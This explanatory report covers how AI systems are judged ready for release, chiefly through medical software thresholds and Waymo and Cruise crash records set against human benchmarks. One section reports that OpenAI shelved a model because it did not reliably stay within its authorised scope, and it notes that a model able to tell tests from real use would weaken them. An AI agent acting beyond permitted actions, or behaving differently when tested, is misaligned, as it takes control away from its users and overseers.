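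The program passed, but in a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, nearly half of its referrals would be unnecessary. It would refer about 87 of every 100 diseased patients and 84 of every 900 healthy ones. That may be worthwhile for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination, but the program's sensitivity and specificity aren't enough to judge whether it is.

The FDA has kept using measured performance as it has approved more programs. Its 2018 decision created a category of device with its own requirements, and the agency has since cleared competing products such as EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Software updates make earlier test results less relevant. Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a developer can describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without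 a new application. The UN driving rules are stricter on one point. According to Bennett Jones, an ADS cannot rely on software that modifies itself by learning while in use.

### An AI agent held back

OpenAI planned to release an AI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters article, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. An agent's authorised scope consists of the actions and systems its user has permitted. For example, an agent permitted to repair one program should not change another computer's settings to finish faster.

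The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a product, since a delay costs the company money. It is less useful to outsiders judging the next release, because OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the model exceeded its scope, on which tasks, or what rate would have been acceptable. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework describes levels of dangerous capability in words, such as how far a model could help with cyberattacks. It gives no numerical pass mark for how reliably a model must keep to its permissions.

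A numerical limit on an agent's violations would be easier to test than a car's death rate, because a developer can run many copies of an agent at once. By the rule of three, 30,000 varied tasks without a violation would support a rate below 1 in 10,000. The choice of limit would still matter, because at a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 violations a day, some trivial and some possibly serious. The test tasks would have to resemble real ones, and the result would mean little if the model could distinguish the test from real use.

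### Pass marks and safety cases

A fixed threshold suited IDx-DR because the program has a single task, the disease was common among the patients in the trial, and specialists could establish the right answer. A self-driving car has thousands of tasks, and its worst failures are too rare to count before release. A regulator could still give it a driving test like the one people take, but would have to be careful about how much to conclude from a pass.

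Suppose the test has 20 scenarios and a car handles each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. The car has a 36 per cent chance of passing them all. If the developer can take the test five times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 89 per cent. Developers may also tune the software to the 20 scenarios, as they may with any fixed list of failure modes. Limiting repeated attempts and using scenarios that the developer has not seen would reduce both problems.

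A safety case can cover matters that a driving test leaves out, such as the quality of the simulator, the effect of an update or the number of remote operators. But the developer chooses the claims and supplies the evidence, so readers have to notice what is missing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside assessors have the technical capacity to judge an ADS across the full range of real situations. If it is right, that is a good reason to train better assessors, because leaving the decision to the manufacturer would not make the evidence easier to judge.

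The two methods also work together. An authority can require a car to pass a set of manoeuvres before considering the safety case, so that it rejects a car that drives through red lights, however well the safety case is written. Within the safety case, the developer can set a numerical target for each claim before testing begins, as the IDx-DR researchers did. Waymo already sets its targets in advance, but nobody outside the company can check whether it later changed them.

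A developer that wants to keep its targets secret could file them with the authority before each evaluation. The authority could also keep the predicted collision rate on file and compare it with the crash records a year later.

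## How have systems judged ready performed in use?

Deciding to release a system involves predicting how it will behave, and driverless cars now have a long enough crash record to check some of these predictions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, where its cars have still driven few miles.

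The human figures come from police records. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that people don't report. The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rate taken as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
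|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

Without the allowance for unreported injuries, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 700 and the reduction 74 per cent.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, estimated that reduction at 96 per cent, with an interval from 87 to 99 per cent. The difference is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

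*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 federal incident reports on automated cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Waymo accounted for about two-thirds of the reports, and its driverless mileage roughly tripled between those years, so the increase does not by itself show that the cars became less safe.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies at the time had to report almost any contact with another vehicle or object, while people often don't call the police even after a real crash. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person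 would have reported each one.

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of these crashes. The researchers judged 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and counted all 64. That gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89).

The result depends on how the researchers sorted the crash descriptions. Counting only the 25 clear cases would give a reduction of 88 per cent, while counting all 372 crashes would put Waymo's rate 83 per cent above the human rate. For the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have to have been wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected. Federal records mention the police in 16 per cent of the rejected crashes across all companies. If the same share of Waymo's rejected crashes should have been counted, the reduction would still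 be 44 per cent.

The study's narrower comparisons are much less certain. Its estimated rate of crashes with cyclists is 19 per cent above the human rate, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to 269 per cent above it. Waymo's longer record includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

Driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort federal crash reports from all operators by type. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them. Careful following would produce that pattern, but so would abrupt braking, which concerned Koopman and Widen. The IIHS study is a better test because it compares rates per mile. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars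 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended human drivers, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference.

### Two human records for one city

The two studies estimate very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues gives 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from the choice of streets. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive.

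The choice of benchmark affects the conclusions. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the IIHS data imply 76 per cent fewer. For all police-reportable crashes there, the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35 per cent. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the streets its cars use, but a company free to choose its benchmark could greatly improve its result without changing the car. Waymo publishes its data by location, so others can repeat the calculation with different weights.

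### What the mileage shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Human drivers in the same cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately. A fleet with that rate would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so the result is weak evidence about deaths, as the zero-failure bound implies.

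At the same rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. If its cars had been in no more than one fatal crash, the record would show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was below the human one. Two crashes would be slightly too many. The count includes crashes that Waymo's cars didn't cause, such as one in January 2025 in which a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

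Three crashes caused serious injuries or deaths, compared with an expected 58, which is much stronger evidence. This makes a lower death rate likely on these streets, but the record excludes freeways, where higher speeds could change the proportion of serious crashes that are fatal.

### Koopman's objections

Koopman doubts that such averages are enough to call the cars safe. One of his objections is that the software keeps changing, so the record mixes past versions with the current one. Waymo replies that researchers also pool versions and manufacturers when they study automatic braking, and that it judges each new version as part of its release process.

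Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles for some safety problems in a new version to show up within weeks. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. The fleet drove about 92 million more in the same areas over the next six months, or 3.5 million a week. At that pace, a new version would have about 14 injury crashes in six weeks at Waymo's usual rate and 80 at the rate for human drivers, so a large deterioration would be obvious. But it would probably have no serious-injury crashes in that time, so a doubling of the serious-injury rate would go unnoticed.

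Koopman also objects that remote workers help the cars, so the record isn't evidence of what the software could do alone. Waymo answers that remote assistance has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found its program in line with industry practice. The safety of the whole service is what matters to a passenger, but a record of the whole service applies only while enough remote workers are available. The San Francisco power cut showed that their availability can change within hours.

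Empty driverless cars make the injury figures look better because they have nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. If they had carried passengers and injuries had been as common as in the occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 81. Jang found that empty cars had a larger effect on a different measure, the share of more severe crashes that injured someone. That share was 28 per cent for driverless cars and 66 per cent for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises their share to 44 per cent, which closes about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is 82 per cent.

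Empty driving also adds traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes per mile of passenger travel would be 36 per cent of the human rate per vehicle mile, twice the published 18 per cent. That would still be a large improvement on people driving themselves. Human taxis drive empty too, so Waymo's advantage over them would shrink less.

Koopman also criticises the human baseline because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says the average driver is the right comparison for its effect on present traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the point about old cars, though it doesn't isolate sober drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86 and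 90 per cent fewer than people in recent cars. These results imply that people in recent cars had about 14 per cent fewer property claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than the average driver, so newer equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

Past crash data can offer the least reassurance on the objection about expansion. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS President David Harkey limited his conclusion to "a limited scale". Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. In August 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston, and it has been preparing to drive without a human in Denver, where winters bring snow. The cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall. Waymo argues that good results so far support its way of deciding when to enter a new place. All five areas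 have fewer injury crashes than their benchmarks, with reductions from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, but these results do not show how the cars perform on ice.

### The fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

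Cruise had specified different responses to different collisions. According to its recall filing, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side impact, for which the response was to move out of traffic. The car should have stayed still, because pulling over is safe only if the car can detect that nobody is underneath it or in its way.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it had driven roughly 5 million miles without a human driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5 and 39 per cent, so road testing would probably have missed it. An analyst could have found it by asking when the command to pull over would be dangerous, which is one of the questions in STPA.

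California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operation everywhere. The state said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still in such cases. The new software got little testing on public roads because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

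### School buses, roadworks and fire engines

A car can break an important rule many times without crashing. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and Waymo designed its cars to do so. In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign weren't visible to it.

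Cameras on Austin school buses recorded Waymo cars passing the buses illegally. The school district reported 19 illegal passes in the autumn of 2025, including five after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day, but the company kept operating. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which already had a newer update. The district later recorded more passes, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The updates may have reduced illegal passes but did not eliminate them.

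These passes injured nobody, so they don't appear in the injury statistics. A fair comparison with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

The same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, and that its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles per hour. That estimate assumes the human would have approached at the same speed, but a careful driver might have passed the school more slowly.

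At roadworks, a self-driving car has to follow temporary signs and barriers that contradict its map. In August 2023, a Cruise car drove into wet concrete at a site in San Francisco. NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024 after reports that its cars had hit gates and chains, driven on the wrong side of the road and entered construction zones. Waymo then recalled more than 1,200 cars in May 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Waymo's filing listed 16 collisions with barriers such as gates and chains between 2022 and 2024, and the company had already installed new software.

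NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025. Fewer collisions with barriers would be good evidence that the update helped cars avoid them, but a car that drives through an empty work zone without touching anything may leave no crash report. Measuring that failure requires the company's own driving logs or complaints from road crews.

California requires operators of driverless cars to give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars, but in January 2023 San Francisco firefighters had to break a Cruise car's window to stop it from driving over their hoses. City transport officials described the incident in a letter to the state regulator. By August the fire department had recorded 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work that year.

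California responded with a law that requires driverless car companies, from July 2026, to keep a dedicated line for emergency services and to direct cars away from an area within two minutes of an official message. An instruction to leave doesn't help when a car can't move until a remote worker responds, as happened to many during the power cut.

### Other operators

There is much less public evidence on other operators, mainly because they publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found a higher driverless crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, based on about three-quarters of a million Cruise miles and a million Waymo miles. The IIHS study judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes possibly reportable, but could not calculate a rate because it lacked mileage for the whole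 period.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, ten of them possibly reportable. None of the 53 was in the driverless categories, so they are little evidence of how its driverless service performs. After an empty Zoox car misjudged another vehicle's movement and crashed in Las Vegas in April 2025, the company recalled its software. It issued another recall that December because its cars sometimes crossed the centre line near intersections. Zoox had found 62 cases in its own data and reported no crashes from them, so its monitoring caught the problem before anyone was hurt.

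Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. A crash rate from that period would measure the software and the employee together. Tesla's much larger mileage figures for its driver assistance system have the same limitation, because a human driver supervises it. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of what happened from its 2025 federal crash reports on the robotaxis. The IIHS researchers could not have used their method to judge crashes without descriptions, and they recommend that NHTSA bar companies from completely redacting them. They also want every operator to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving.

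Jang's method doesn't need mileage data, but it can't show whether an operator's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. Its results for driverless cars in general come mostly from Waymo, which accounts for 79 or 99.8 per cent of the crashes, depending on the definition of "driverless".

### Foreseeable failures and failures of scale

City drivers can be expected to encounter school buses, roadworks and fire hoses. The systems failed in particular versions of these situations, such as a bus seen from the side, and the fixes did not cover enough versions. Waymo's release criteria include compliance with traffic law, yet its cars illegally passed school buses in Austin. This suggests either that its tests included too few kinds of bus encounter or that it accepted some violations. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the pass mark Waymo used.

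Other failures were much harder to foresee. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The software had wrongly predicted which way the pickup would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software, whereas two human drivers might have guessed differently. Waymo updated the software across its fleet and later filed a recall.

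A large fleet also meets rare situations sooner. At 3.5 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would meet a once-in-10-million-mile event about every three weeks. The hundred-car test fleet in the RAND example would take almost six months. No single car could have revealed the backlog of requests during the power cut, but engineers could have looked for it by simulating hundreds of cars that all needed help at once. Testing how a car responds to a stopped school bus, by contrast, requires only one car, a borrowed bus and an empty car park, and testers can repeat the encounter from every angle before the cars carry passengers.
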